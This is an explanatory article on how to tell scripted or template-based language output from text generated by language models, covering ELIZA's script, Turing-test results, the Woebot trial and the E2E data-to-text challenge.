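# Telling scripted, template-based language output from generated language

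## Templates, language models and the systems between them

Natural language generation is the branch of computing that deals with programs that write ordinary human language, from train announcements and weather reports to chatbot replies. The first company to sell such software dates from 1990 (van Miltenburg and Lin, 2025, *Natural Language Generation*), and newsrooms had automated their reports on sports matches, earthquakes and elections years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

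A scripted system replies only with text that people prepared in advance, either whole sentences or sentences with blanks for the program to fill. A generative system composes its reply piece by piece, using a probability distribution over text learned from a large body of writing. Readers often cannot tell from a single reply which method produced it. Several older techniques fall between these two extremes, and many products combine methods.

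### Prepared text

The simplest kind is canned text, a fixed reply stored in advance with no blanks to fill. Wahde and Virgolin (2022), in *Conversational Agents*, give an example in AIML, a markup language for writing chatbots. One rule pairs the question "What is your name" with the answer "My name is Alice", and another maps "What are you called" to the same answer.

A template is a prepared sentence or passage with slots, which the program fills from data, a word list or the user's own words. *Real versus Template-Based Natural Language Generation* (van Deemter, Krahmer and Theune, 2005) gives the example of a railway announcement. The program starts from a database record with train 306, location Aberdeen and time 10:00. It matches the record to the template "[train] is leaving [town] now" and looks up the words for the two slots in a table. This template applies only when the departure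 time is close to the present, and past or future departures need other templates. On this account, canned text is a borderline case, a template with no slots.

The output set is all the texts that a program, or one part of it, can produce. Here, 300 trains and 40 towns give 300 × 40 = 12,000 possible announcements, some of them false because not every train calls at every town. A person can check them by reading just the sentence pattern and the two word lists, since every announcement has the same form.

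A slot can also hold another template. Suppose [train] can be filled with the phrase "the [time] to [town]". With 1,440 minutes in the day and 40 destinations, the phrase has 57,600 versions and the announcement about 2.3 million. If a phrase can contain a slot of its own kind, as in "the train behind [train]", the number of possible outputs is unlimited. *Document Automation Architectures and Technologies* (2021) describes YAG, a template-based generator from 2003 that supports nested and recursive templates. So even an infinite output set doesn't prove that a program works like a language model. A person can still read each template in a template system and each rule for combining them.

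A retrieval system searches a large store of past conversations for the sentence most similar to the user's message and returns the whole reply that followed it. Wahde and Virgolin describe a common way to measure similarity. The program turns each sentence into a list of numbers, one for each word in the dictionary. Each number is the word's frequency in the sentence multiplied by a weight, log(M/M_w), where M is the number of sentences in the store and M_w is the number that contain the word. The weight makes rare words such as "platform" count for far more than common ones such as "the". In a store of 1,000 sentences, a word that occurs in 900 of them gets a weight of about 0.1, and a word that occurs in five gets about 5.3. The program treats the lists as vectors and picks the stored sentence whose vector is closest in direction to that of the user's message. This basic method ignores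 word order and treats "mystery" and "conundrum" as unrelated words. Later systems use neural networks for the matching instead. With either method, the reply is a sentence that somebody wrote earlier, so retrieval is a form of canned text, although if the store is large enough, nobody on the product's staff may have read that sentence.

### Grammars

Grammar-based generation uses no stored sentences. In the version that van Deemter and colleagues describe, the program takes the same record for train 306, determines that 10:00 is effectively now, and builds an intermediate form that represents a leaving event in the present tense, with "this train", Aberdeen and "now" as its parts. Rules of English then turn this form into "This train is leaving Aberdeen now." Passengers would notice little difference from the template, but people wrote the rules that produced the sentence, not the sentence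 itself or a version of it with blanks.

Programs of this kind can also merge and reorder facts. In *NLG vs Templates*, Reiter (2016) says a good system should turn three separate statements (John was hungry, John was cold, John ate an apple) into "John was hungry, so he ate an apple. He was also cold." He places this ability at the fourth of five levels of sophistication. The three lower levels are mail merge, templates inside a programming language, and templates with small grammatical aids, such as forming the plural "children" from "child". The top level is programs that plan whole documents. Reiter writes that everyone would call the lowest level templates and the highest generation, but he sees no agreement about the levels between. The boundaries look soft in practice. TG/2, the system in *Best-First Surface Realization*, combines canned text, templates and grammar rules in a single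 formalism, and van Deemter and colleagues deny that there is any crisp distinction.

Statistical methods entered the field through these grammars. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2017) describes systems that produce candidate sentences with a hand-made grammar and then filter them using statistics. Other systems extract the grammar from a treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammatical analyses. Grammar-based programs become more like language models as they rely more on statistics. A program with purely hand-written rules is neither scripted nor generative under the definitions above, because it stores no sentences and has learned no probabilities.

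### Language models

A language model has no list of replies and no hand-written grammar. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the draw is a token that marks the end. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, write the probability of a whole reply y₁…y_N to a prompt x as a product of these steps:

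P(y₁…y_N | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_N | x, y₁…y_N₋₁)

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰ different strings of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴. The railway template allowed 12,000 strings. The larger number is misleading, though, because nearly all of those strings are gibberish and the model gives them negligible probability. After "The 10:00 train to", for example, a place name is much more likely than "although". Common sampling routines also exclude the least likely tokens at each step, which reduces the probability of a great many strings to zero.

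Yang and colleagues measure how much of this space a model uses. Their "branching factor" is the number of equally likely options that would leave as much uncertainty per token as the model's actual distribution does, calculated as the exponential of the average entropy per token. They worked mainly with Llama 2 and Llama 3, two openly available model families that are now several generations old. In each family they compared base models, trained only to predict text, with aligned models, trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. At the start of a reply, the branching factor was about 12 in base models and about 1.2 in aligned ones. Overall, alignment cut it by a factor of two to five.

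A branching factor of B over N tokens corresponds to B^N equally likely replies. Over twenty tokens, a constant branching factor of 1.2 gives 1.2²⁰, or about 38 replies, and a constant 12 gives about 4 × 10²¹. The second figure is too high for base models, because the branching factor usually declines as a reply goes on. The 38 replies are for a single prompt, so they should be compared with the one sentence the railway template yields for a single departure, not with the figure of 12,000.

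An aligned model can therefore be very repetitive without working like a template. The two respond differently to unusual input. When Yang and colleagues replaced a model's preceding text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued generating. The railway template produces a sentence of the same form whatever goes into its slots.

Language models have not replaced the older methods. Reiter (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, still considers rules the best way to build some applications. Van Miltenburg and Lin give two reasons: rule-based and template-based systems do not hallucinate (produce fluent statements with no basis in the data), and developers can make small changes to their output more easily. Their output can still be false, since an error in the timetable record, for example, will be repeated in the announcement.

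### Method, novelty and understanding

When people call a text "templated" or "AI-generated", they often treat three separate questions as one: how the program produces its text, whether the text is new, and whether the program understands what the user typed.

A text can be new in several senses. It is new as a string if nobody has written exactly those words in that order before. A template may well produce a new string the first time it announces that train 306 is leaving Aberdeen, but a retrieval system never does, because it only returns text that already exists.

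A finer test measures n-gram novelty, the share of a text's n-word sequences that do not occur in the training data. "Train 306 is leaving Aberdeen now" contains three four-word sequences. If only "is leaving Aberdeen now" occurs in the data, the sentence's novelty at n = 4 is two thirds. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) applies this kind of test to OLMo and Pythia, two families of models whose training text is searchable, using 250 prompts from each of three task collections. It then combines originality with a quality score by taking their harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low, so random words would score badly despite being highly original.

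A text can also be new or repetitive in its sentence structure. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces each word with its part of speech and runs a standard compression program over the result. The more the sequence shrinks, the more repetitive the grammar is. The study also computes the share of a text's tokens that fall inside frequent patterns, such as determiner, adjective, noun. It calls these patterns "syntactic templates", which can mislead because researchers find them in finished text, and a program need not have stored them. "Part-of-speech templates" is a safer term. By this measure, the 12,000 train announcements are nearly identical, no matter how many of them are new strings.

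None of these tests shows how a text was produced. If a language model replies "You're welcome", the reply isn't new in any sense, but the model still generated it token by token.

A program can be good at understanding language without generating any. In CALM, a design for business chatbots from the company Rasa, a language model reads the conversation and translates the user's latest message into commands. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "I want to transfer $55 to John", which becomes three commands that start a money transfer, set the recipient to John and set the amount to 55. The model also handles indirect answers. When the chatbot asks whether the user is travelling in economy class and the user types "sadly", the model records a yes. A developer wrote the chatbot's questions, such as "How much do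 you want to send?", in advance.

Gmail's Smart Reply is an even clearer case, because its neural network would be a generative system if it were not restricted to a fixed set of responses. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a network trained on a large corpus of messages that could produce a response to any email, but without the restriction its responses could include "your the best!", "thanks hon!" or "Leave me alone". So the engineers compiled a set of approved responses and arranged them in a tree by their opening words. The network still scored one token after another, but the search dropped any beginning that did not match an approved response. In 2016 the system was assisting with 10% of mobile replies in Google's Inbox app. A later version, described in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), kept the fixed set.

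A system can therefore use AI without generating text. Wahde and Virgolin object to the common split between "rule-based" and "AI" systems, arguing that rules are part of AI and that machine learning can tune a rule-based system. They prefer to divide systems into interpretable ones and black boxes. That division helps someone who must explain a decision, but it doesn't show whether a system's text is scripted or generated. Every suggestion Smart Reply can make is on a list, for example, although nobody can easily trace why its network ranks one above another.

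### Components and products

Each component of a product, such as the part that interprets input, the part that writes replies or a filter, therefore needs its own classification. In CALM's basic design, a generative component interprets input and a scripted one writes replies, so a single label for the whole chatbot would be wrong about one of them.

Woebot, a mental health chatbot, shows how labels go astray. Its maker, Woebot Health, noted that people widely described it as "AI-powered", while staff writers had composed every line and clinicians had reviewed it. Learned classifiers helped to steer the conversation through a large decision tree. That is a company's account of its own product, but Scientific American likewise found that the software only chose among pre-written texts. (The company announced that it would retire the app on 30 June 2025, as HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting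 Down Its App* (2025) reported.)

In October 2023 the company also tested a version with generated replies. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025) reports a two-week trial in which 81 adults used this version and 79 used a rules-based one. The generative version combined a language model with classifiers and filters. One classifier checked everything users typed for signs that they intended to harm themselves or others. If it found any, the system kept the message from the language model and offered to open a page of helplines. Another classifier caught off-topic messages, and further filters checked the model's text before the user saw it.

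The distinction matters to a safety assessor because people can read prepared replies, or the templates and word lists behind them, before a product is released. They can only sample generated replies, and the size of the sample limits what they can conclude.

The Woebot team used both kinds of sampling available to it. Before the trial, testers played 42 invented personas and saw no replies that broke the model's rules, which forbade medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions. Afterwards, the team read all 2,207 replies the model had generated for participants. None broke the rules, but four were still unwelcome. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth, to someone who had typed only that they felt "hungover", said that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". A clinician reviewing a script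 could have removed that line, but here the reviewers found it only after a participant had read it.

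## ELIZA: a chatbot that runs a script

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, usually considered the first chatbot, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His paper *ELIZA* (1966) includes the program's complete script as an appendix. The script fills about two printed pages, so a reviewer can read all of ELIZA's prepared text in a few minutes.

ELIZA loads its rules of conversation from a separate script, and by 1966 there were scripts in Welsh and German as well as English. The most famous script, DOCTOR, imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns the patient's statements into questions. Weizenbaum picked this setting because a therapist can appear to know nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Jeff Shrager argues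 that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret such exchanges and never set out to build a chatbot.

### From a sentence to a reply

In the conversation Weizenbaum published, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in the script's list of keywords. When it reaches a comma or full stop, it drops everything after the mark if it has already found a keyword, and everything before the mark if it hasn't. "Well" is not a keyword, so ELIZA drops it and keeps "my boyfriend made me come here."

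During the same pass, ELIZA follows the script's rules to replace "my" with "your" and "me" with "you", which turns the text into "your boyfriend made you come here".

Keywords have ranks, and the highest-ranked one in the sentence normally decides which rules apply. Here "my", with a rank of 2, is the highest-ranked keyword. Weizenbaum shows why ranks matter with the sentence "I know everybody laughed at me". If ELIZA acted on "I", it might reply "You say you know everybody laughed at you". The script ranks "everybody" higher, so ELIZA can reply "Who in particular are you thinking of", on the theory that people who say "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind. ELIZA keeps the other keywords on a list, and some rules send it to the next one.

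Each keyword has one or more patterns, which Weizenbaum calls decomposition rules, and ELIZA tries them in order. In a pattern, 0 stands for any number of words, including none. The first pattern for "my" is 0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0, which requires a family word such as "mother" somewhere after "your". The script doesn't list "boyfriend" as a family word, so this pattern fails. The next pattern, 0 YOUR 0, matches and splits the text into three parts: nothing, "your", and "boyfriend made you come here".

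The pattern has four reassembly rules, most of them templates with numbered slots. The first is YOUR 3, where 3 stands for the third part of the input. ELIZA fills the slot and prints YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.

ELIZA also records which rule it used. The next sentence that matches the same pattern gets the next rule, and after the last rule ELIZA returns to the first. The published conversation contains a full cycle for the family pattern. Its rules are TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY, then WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY 5, then YOUR 4, then WHAT ELSE COMES TO MIND WHEN YOU THINK OF YOUR 4. Four of the user's sentences match this pattern, two about a mother and two about a father, and the four replies follow the rules in that order.

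DOCTOR also uses the word "my" for a feature that Weizenbaum calls MEMORY. Whenever "my" is the top-ranked keyword in a sentence, ELIZA prepares a second reply from one of four special templates, chosen at random, and stores it in a queue. When a later sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA sometimes prints the oldest reply in the queue. Otherwise it prints canned text such as PLEASE GO ON.

The published conversation ends with this trick. The user types only "Bullies." and ELIZA asks whether this is connected with the boyfriend's having made the user come there, which the user had mentioned at the start. ELIZA had stored the question many sentences earlier and would have printed it even if the user had typed "Bananas," though it reads like an insight into the relationship.

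In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe how they got an early version of the original code running again from a printout in Weizenbaum's archives. With the 1966 script and almost the same inputs, the code reproduced the published conversation except at two points, where it lacks a function that Weizenbaum's article describes.

The transcripts also contain inputs that expose ELIZA's rules. When someone typed "your foot itches", ELIZA printed WHY ARE YOU CONCERNED OVER MY FOOT ITCHES. It had changed "your" to "my" and put everything after that word into the template's slot. The template works if the slot receives a noun, such as "foot", but here it received most of a sentence. "Your spoon is too big" produced WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN SPOON IS TOO BIG. Typed a second time, it produced ARE YOU WORRIED ABOUT SOMEONE ELSES SPOON IS TOO BIG. By repeating one awkward sentence,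 a user can make ELIZA go through its templates one by one while the contents of the slot stay the same.

### New strings from a fixed script

WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN SPOON IS TOO BIG was probably a new sentence when ELIZA printed it, even though the program only joined words from its script (WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN) to words from the user (SPOON IS TOO BIG).

The railway template filled its slots from lists of trains and towns. A few of ELIZA's slots are also closed. I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE 5 accepts only "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick", so it has four possible replies. Most slots are open. WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM 4 takes whatever the user types after "you are". The rule doesn't limit the number of words, but even if users type exactly four from a vocabulary of 10,000, this template alone has 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, possible outputs, all starting with the same six words.

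Measures of novelty can't separate the user's contribution from the program's. Suppose someone types "You are a lighthouse full of angry accountants". ELIZA's published rules allow the reply WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM A LIGHTHOUSE FULL OF ANGRY ACCOUNTANTS. Of the nine four-word sequences in this reply, three lie entirely within the template, and the other six include the user's words and occur nowhere in the script. In an n-gram test against the script, two-thirds of the reply would therefore count as new, and a longer sentence from the user would raise that share.

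A new string doesn't prove that a reply was generated. An assessor has to undo the pronoun swaps, remove the words the user supplied and check whether the rest is new. In ELIZA's replies, the rest is a line from the script. The user's words in a reply don't prove that a script produced it either, since language models often repeat what people type. Variety is equally weak evidence of generation. ELIZA gives different replies to the same sentence because it cycles through its rules, and it makes a random choice when it stores a memory.

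Open slots also limit how much a reviewer can learn by reading a script in advance. The template IS IT BECAUSE YOU ARE 4 THAT YOU CAME TO ME, where 4 marks the slot, looks harmless. But if a user types "I am starving myself", ELIZA can reply IS IT BECAUSE YOU ARE STARVING YOURSELF THAT YOU CAME TO ME, a poor answer to a serious disclosure. A scripted health chatbot can avoid this problem by using only canned text and closed slots.

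### ELIZA as a baseline in Turing tests

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he gave no numbers. Recent Turing tests provide numbers because researchers included ELIZA as a simple program to compare with language models.

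*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes a public online test in which each judge talked to one partner for up to five minutes. Across the 4,730 games analysed, judges took human partners for human in 66% of games and the best version of GPT-4 in 49.7%. They took ELIZA for human in 22% of its 171 games, and the best version of GPT-3.5 in 20% of its 79. Those samples are too small to rank the two, but ELIZA, a script from 1966, was at least competitive with a language model from the early ChatGPT period.

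Judges in that experiment had nobody to compare their partner with. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used a stricter design in which each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and had to pick the human after five minutes. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a recruitment website for paid studies, and they took turns as judge and human partner. The machines' messages were delayed to imitate the time a person takes to read and type.

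ELIZA appeared as a modern Python program based on the DOCTOR script. Two of the language models played under two prompts. The minimal prompt instructed the model to convince the judge that it was human and supplied background facts. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. In the version for Prolific workers, this character was 19, mostly replied in fewer than five words and never ended a sentence with a full stop.

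The table gives the win rates in Jones and Bergen, meaning the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| System | Students | Prolific workers | Overall | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
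| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

Judges picked the real person over ELIZA in 77% of games, well above the 50% expected from random guessing, so they weren't simply inattentive. They did much worse than random guessing against GPT-4.5 with a persona.

The experiment asked judges to tell people from machines, so it is only indirect evidence about whether they can tell scripted text from generated text. ELIZA and GPT-4o produce text by different methods, yet judges mistook them for people about equally often. With about 130 games each, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus seven percentage points. GPT-4.5 used the same method under both prompts, but the persona doubled its win rate. Judges seem to have responded to style far more than to method.

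The judges' explanations support this reading. Many who chose ELIZA as the human did so because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote, "They were sarcastic", and another, "I don't think AI would be so rude". In a different game, the judge rejected the real person in favour of ELIZA, commenting, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile". People whose idea of machine writing comes from polite, helpful language models can evidently mistake a curt script for a person.

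Familiarity with the technology didn't reliably help either. In 2023 Jones and Bergen found that judges who knew more about language models or had played more games were more accurate. In 2025 neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots had a significant effect in either group. The judges' strategies seem to have mattered more. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, but the most accurate were those who typed something strange or tried to override the machine's instructions. Few judges did this, and GPT-4o classified the strategies, so the result is suggestive at best. It is consistent with the foot and spoon examples from ELIZA, which showed that a script's author prepares for ordinary conversation.

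An assessor who forms an impression from a few replies has less evidence than these judges, who could choose their own questions and compare the answers with a real person's. That impression shouldn't count for much in a safety assessment.

### ELIZA's rules in a Transformer

A component built on a Transformer is not necessarily generative, so knowing what kind of program is inside a product may be no better a guide to whether its replies are scripted than reading them. Nearly all of today's language models are Transformers, a type of neural network made up of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, units that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one.

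In *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024), Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen worked out how a Transformer could run ELIZA's rules. They specified what each layer should compute in a simplified code for Transformer operations, but did not train a model for this part of the work or turn the whole design into a finished network. They also simplified ELIZA, for example by ranking its patterns directly instead of ranking its keywords.

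The design matches a pattern one symbol per layer. For example, suppose the pattern is 0 YOU 0 ME and the input is "It seems that you hate me". The first layer handles the opening 0, which accepts anything, so every word passes. The second checks for "you" and marks the fourth word. The third handles the other 0 and marks every word after "you". The fourth checks for "me" directly after a position that fits the pattern so far and finds it in the last word, which completes the match.

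Each layer needs two attention heads for this. One attends only to the previous word, which is enough to check a fixed word such as "me". The other attends to all the words so far, because a 0 can match any number of words and the network has to detect a "you" anywhere earlier. The same two heads can check every pattern in the script at once. At the end, each word is labeled with the number of the part it belongs to, and "hate" is part 3.

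The network then writes its reply one word at a time. For WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU, it outputs the fixed words until it reaches the slot, and there it must copy part 3 from the input. Friedman and colleagues describe two ways to do this:

- An induction head takes the last few words of the output, finds the same words in the input and copies whatever comes next there. Repetition can defeat it. Suppose the slot should receive the letters c d e c d f, and the head compares two letters at a time. After the second "c d" it finds the first "c d" in the input and copies e instead of f.
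- A head that works by position counts how many words it has already copied and calculates where the next one stands. Repeated words don't matter, but the arithmetic has to be exact, and earlier research suggests that training rarely produces it reliably.

In the second half of the study, the researchers trained Transformers on ELIZA transcripts, with none of these mechanisms built in. The networks had eight layers and used a modified version of the 2019 GPT-2 architecture. A program generated 32 patterns with matching reply rules, using only the 26 letters of the alphabet in place of English words, and produced transcripts of 100,000 conversations for training and 20,000 for testing.

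The trained networks soon chose the right reply rule almost every time, but they took longer to learn to carry it out, and some errors remained at the end of training. Accuracy fell as the number of letters to copy increased. The memory queue also caused errors, especially when many items had gone in and out of it. Most of the networks seem to have copied by content, as an induction head does, because those trained on text with few repeats did much worse on text with many repeats.

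One experiment clearly distinguishes these networks from ELIZA. The researchers altered a reply earlier in the transcript so that it appeared to come from a different rule in the cycle. The network almost always continued from the altered reply, so it determined its place in the cycle from its own previous output. ELIZA stores that place as a number next to the rules, so editing the transcript would not change it.

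By the definitions used so far, the Transformer designed on paper is a scripted system, because people wrote its rules and it can produce only what those rules allow. The trained Transformers have the same architecture but are generative systems. They compose each reply from learned probabilities, even when it matches ELIZA's exactly, and when they miscopy, they produce a reply that no rule in the script permits. Friedman and colleagues did not examine whether conversational models in actual use rely on similar mechanisms, so their work provides no basis for estimating how often a Transformer in a real product behaves like a script.

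The inference also fails in the other direction. Friedman and colleagues cite a proof by Anthony Hay and Peter Millican that ELIZA is Turing complete. Given enough time and memory, an ELIZA script could therefore carry out any computation, including a language model's, although building one that way would be impractical.

An assessor classifying a component therefore needs to know where its rules or weights came from and whether anything limits its output to prepared text, as Smart Reply's list of approved responses did.

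## Report-writing programs: GoalGetter and the E2E Challenge

ELIZA's users supplied the content of the conversation, so the program needed no facts of its own. A report-writing program starts from data, such as a list of goals scored in a match or a restaurant's price range, so a reader can check each sentence against that data. Researchers call this task data-to-text generation.

In a 1995 paper, Reiter divided programs that write text into two groups. Most manipulated strings of characters, following instructions such as "include this text if condition Y is true, and that text otherwise". The others, which he called linguistically based, worked from a grammar. He guessed that thousands or even millions of programs in everyday use wrote text automatically, and that fewer than ten used linguistic methods.

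Apple's Balloon Help inserted a file's name and type into slots in a text string. It displayed "test data is a(n) Microsoft Word document" because it had no rule for choosing between "a" and "an". Reiter's practical argument for linguistic methods was that they make programs easier to change. If a customer wants every date at the start of its sentence, the developer of a grammar-based program can change a general rule, while the developer of a large template system may have to rewrite hundreds of fragments. But a programmer who only wants to report how often a calculation ran has little use for a grammar, because printing "Number of iterations run: 1" avoids the choice between singular and plural.

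Performance Now, a product that helped managers write staff appraisals from a library of stored phrases, was already hard to place in this division. In Reiter's example, it used "and" to join two phrases about an employee called Bert, began a third with "Additionally", and replaced the name with "he". Reiter admitted that one could call this a simple linguistic system.

### A football report from a template

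Ten years later, van Deemter and colleagues argued that the opposition was false. Their main evidence was GoalGetter, a program that writes football reports in Dutch. Its input includes records like this one, for a goal:

- Team: Ajax
- Player: Kluivert
- Minute: 38
- Goal type: penalty

From this record GoalGetter can produce the Dutch equivalent of "Kluivert scored a penalty in the 38th minute". It uses a syntax-tree template, which has four parts:

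- **The syntax tree** is a grammatical analysis of the sentence with some branches left open. "Scored" is fixed, and there are slots for the player, the goal and the time.
- **The slot fillers** are links to functions that build phrases for the open branches.
- **The condition** determines when the program may use the template. Here, the report must already have given the result of the match, and this goal must be the first one not yet mentioned.
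- **The topics** help the program to group sentences. A template with the topic of goal scoring is available throughout the opening paragraph.

Once the condition holds, the program calls the functions that fill the slots. For the player slot, they can return "Kluivert", "the forward Kluivert", "Ajax player Kluivert", "Ajax' Kluivert", "the striker" or "he". The program then builds a tree for every combination of fillers. For example, if the goal and the time each had two possible phrases, there would be 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 candidate sentences.

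Two checks reduce this number. One applies a version of Chomsky's binding theory, a set of rules about when two expressions in a sentence can refer to the same person. In "Kluivert injured him", for example, "him" cannot be Kluivert. The other check compares each candidate with a record of everyone and everything the report has mentioned so far. "He scored a penalty" fails if the report hasn't yet introduced a player "he" could refer to. The program picks one of the remaining sentences at random to keep its reports varied.

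GoalGetter can therefore write different reports of the same match, use pronouns correctly and avoid clumsy repetition, although people wrote all its templates and it has learned no probabilities. It also handles some cases that seem to need a grammar. To report that two players were sent off, for example, it uses the template "X got a red card" and requires a joint phrase, "A and B", in place of X.

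Van Deemter and colleagues conclude that a program's abilities depend on the grammatical information it contains, not on whether its makers call it template-based. They also point out that templates differ in how much of the sentence is fixed. An earlier program from the same family used long templates, but most of GoalGetter's contain little more than a verb and slots for its subject and objects, which makes them much like entries in a grammar.

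This is a good argument against judging a program by its label, but it succeeds partly because the word "template" now covers trees, agreement rules and pronoun checks that Balloon Help never had. It also compares templates with grammars, and people write both by hand. The blurred border between those two doesn't show that the border between either one and a language model is also blurred.

### What equal power leaves open

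Van Deemter and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that template systems and linguistically based systems are "Turing equivalent", meaning that each kind can generate every set of texts that any computer program could list. They infer that there can be no difference in principle between their outputs.

The result is that, for any set of texts, somebody could build a template system that produces it. It doesn't follow that a particular product's template system can produce a particular sentence. GoalGetter, for example, cannot report a disallowed goal if nobody gave it a template for one.

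Two programs can have the same set of possible outputs and still choose among them differently. One railway program might look up the next departure in the timetable and announce it, while another might pick one of the same 12,000 announcements at random and usually be wrong.

The texts people receive can also be a small part of what a system can write. Reiter quotes an account of an organisation whose letter-writing system had grown to nearly 1,000 form letters, but whose staff were short of time and tended to use 10 to 20 of them. To find out what a deployed system can write, an assessor has to examine its stored templates, their conditions and the data that fills them, because its logs show only what it usually writes.

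### The E2E Challenge

The E2E Challenge compared template programs with neural networks by having them turn the same short lists of facts about restaurants into descriptions. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019) analysed the results for 62 systems from 17 institutions in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*. Given the name The Wrestlers, a cheap price range and a customer rating of 1 out of 5, one person had written that it "offers competitive prices, but isn't rated highly by customers."

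Crowd workers wrote about 50,000 such texts for training and testing. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2018) reports that none of the 630 test records appeared in the training data, even with the restaurants' names removed. Teams got the test records only two weeks before the deadline of 31 October 2017.

Each team named one or two main entries for human evaluation, 20 in all, and the organisers added their own system, TGen. TGen and 12 of the entries were sequence-to-sequence networks, which read the facts and then generate a text piece by piece. Three more entries learned from the data in other ways, two used hand-written rules or grammars, and three used templates.

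TUDA, one of the three template entries, used handwritten templates. The other two, TR2 and FORGe3, used templates that a program extracted from the training texts by replacing the facts with slots. The sentence about The Wrestlers could become "[name] offers competitive prices, but isn't rated highly by customers", which could then describe any cheap restaurant with a low rating.

Crowd workers ranked the systems for naturalness and quality in separate tasks. For naturalness, they judged whether a native speaker could have produced the text, without seeing the facts behind it. For quality, they saw the facts too. Other workers marked missing and added information. The table gives results from Dušek and colleagues for nine of the 21 systems, sorted by variety, which is the number of different three-word sequences in a system's output for the whole test set. A range of ranks means that the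 evaluation could not separate a system from its neighbours.

| System | Method | Different three-word sequences | Quality rank | Naturalness rank | Texts with no missing or added facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR2 | Templates mined from training texts | 4,687 | 15–16 | 20–21 | 73% |
| ADAPT | Neural, with a step to add variety | 3,567 | 17–19 | 18–19 | 51% |
| FORGe3 | Templates mined from training texts | 896 | 15–16 | 20–21 | 60% |
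| TGen | Neural, with a content check | 597 | 3–6 | 4–8 | 69% |
| Slug | Neural, with a content check | 507 | 1 | 2–3 | 74% |
| DANGNT | Hand-written rules | 301 | 3–5 | 5–8 | 74% |
| Sheff2 | Plain neural | 262 | 20–21 | 1 | 26% |
| Gong | Neural, with a content check | 233 | 2–5 | 9–12 | 74% |
| TUDA | Hand-written templates | 143 | 2–4 | 5–10 | 74% |

Sheff2 came first for naturalness and shared last place for quality. One test record described Cotto as a coffee shop near The Bakers, and Sheff2 wrote, "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers." That is good English, so a reader without the record would have no reason to object. TR2 described Cotto correctly, while TGen called it a coffee shop but added a low price range that wasn't in the record.

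The better neural systems reduced these errors by producing several candidate texts, checking which facts each one expressed, and ranking those with missing or added facts lower. None of the neural systems in the bottom two groups for quality had a similar step.

The error figures are rough. Workers found added information in 19% of TUDA's texts, while an automatic script found no errors in any of them. Dušek and colleagues did not check the workers' answers, and they suspect that the script did well on TUDA because the system's few phrasings all matched the script's patterns. Sheff2 was very inaccurate by both methods, at 26% correct by the workers' count and 5% by the script's.

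FORGe3 scored below average on accuracy despite using templates. Its templates came from texts by crowd workers, who often left out facts or added others. In a sample of 50 training texts, 11 omitted facts and 9 added them. A template taken from such a text can repeat the mistake for every restaurant it is used to describe.

The variety column does not show whether a system filled templates or generated its sentences. TR2 and TUDA both filled templates, yet TR2 had the most varied output of all 21 systems and TUDA the least. TR2 came close to the 5,166 sequences in a sample of human texts with one text per record, because its templates preserved the phrasing of many people. Sheff2 and Gong generated their sentences but produced little variety, since plain networks of this type tend to repeat the most frequent phrasing.

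Dušek and colleagues also calculated how uncertain the next word is when the previous word is known, and found the same pattern. The uncertainty for TR2 was 2.60 bits, equivalent to a choice among about six equally likely words (2^2.60). For Sheff2 it was 1.10 bits, or about two words, and for TUDA 0.71 bits, or 1.6 words. An assessor who took variety as a sign of generation would have confidently misclassified TR2 as generated.

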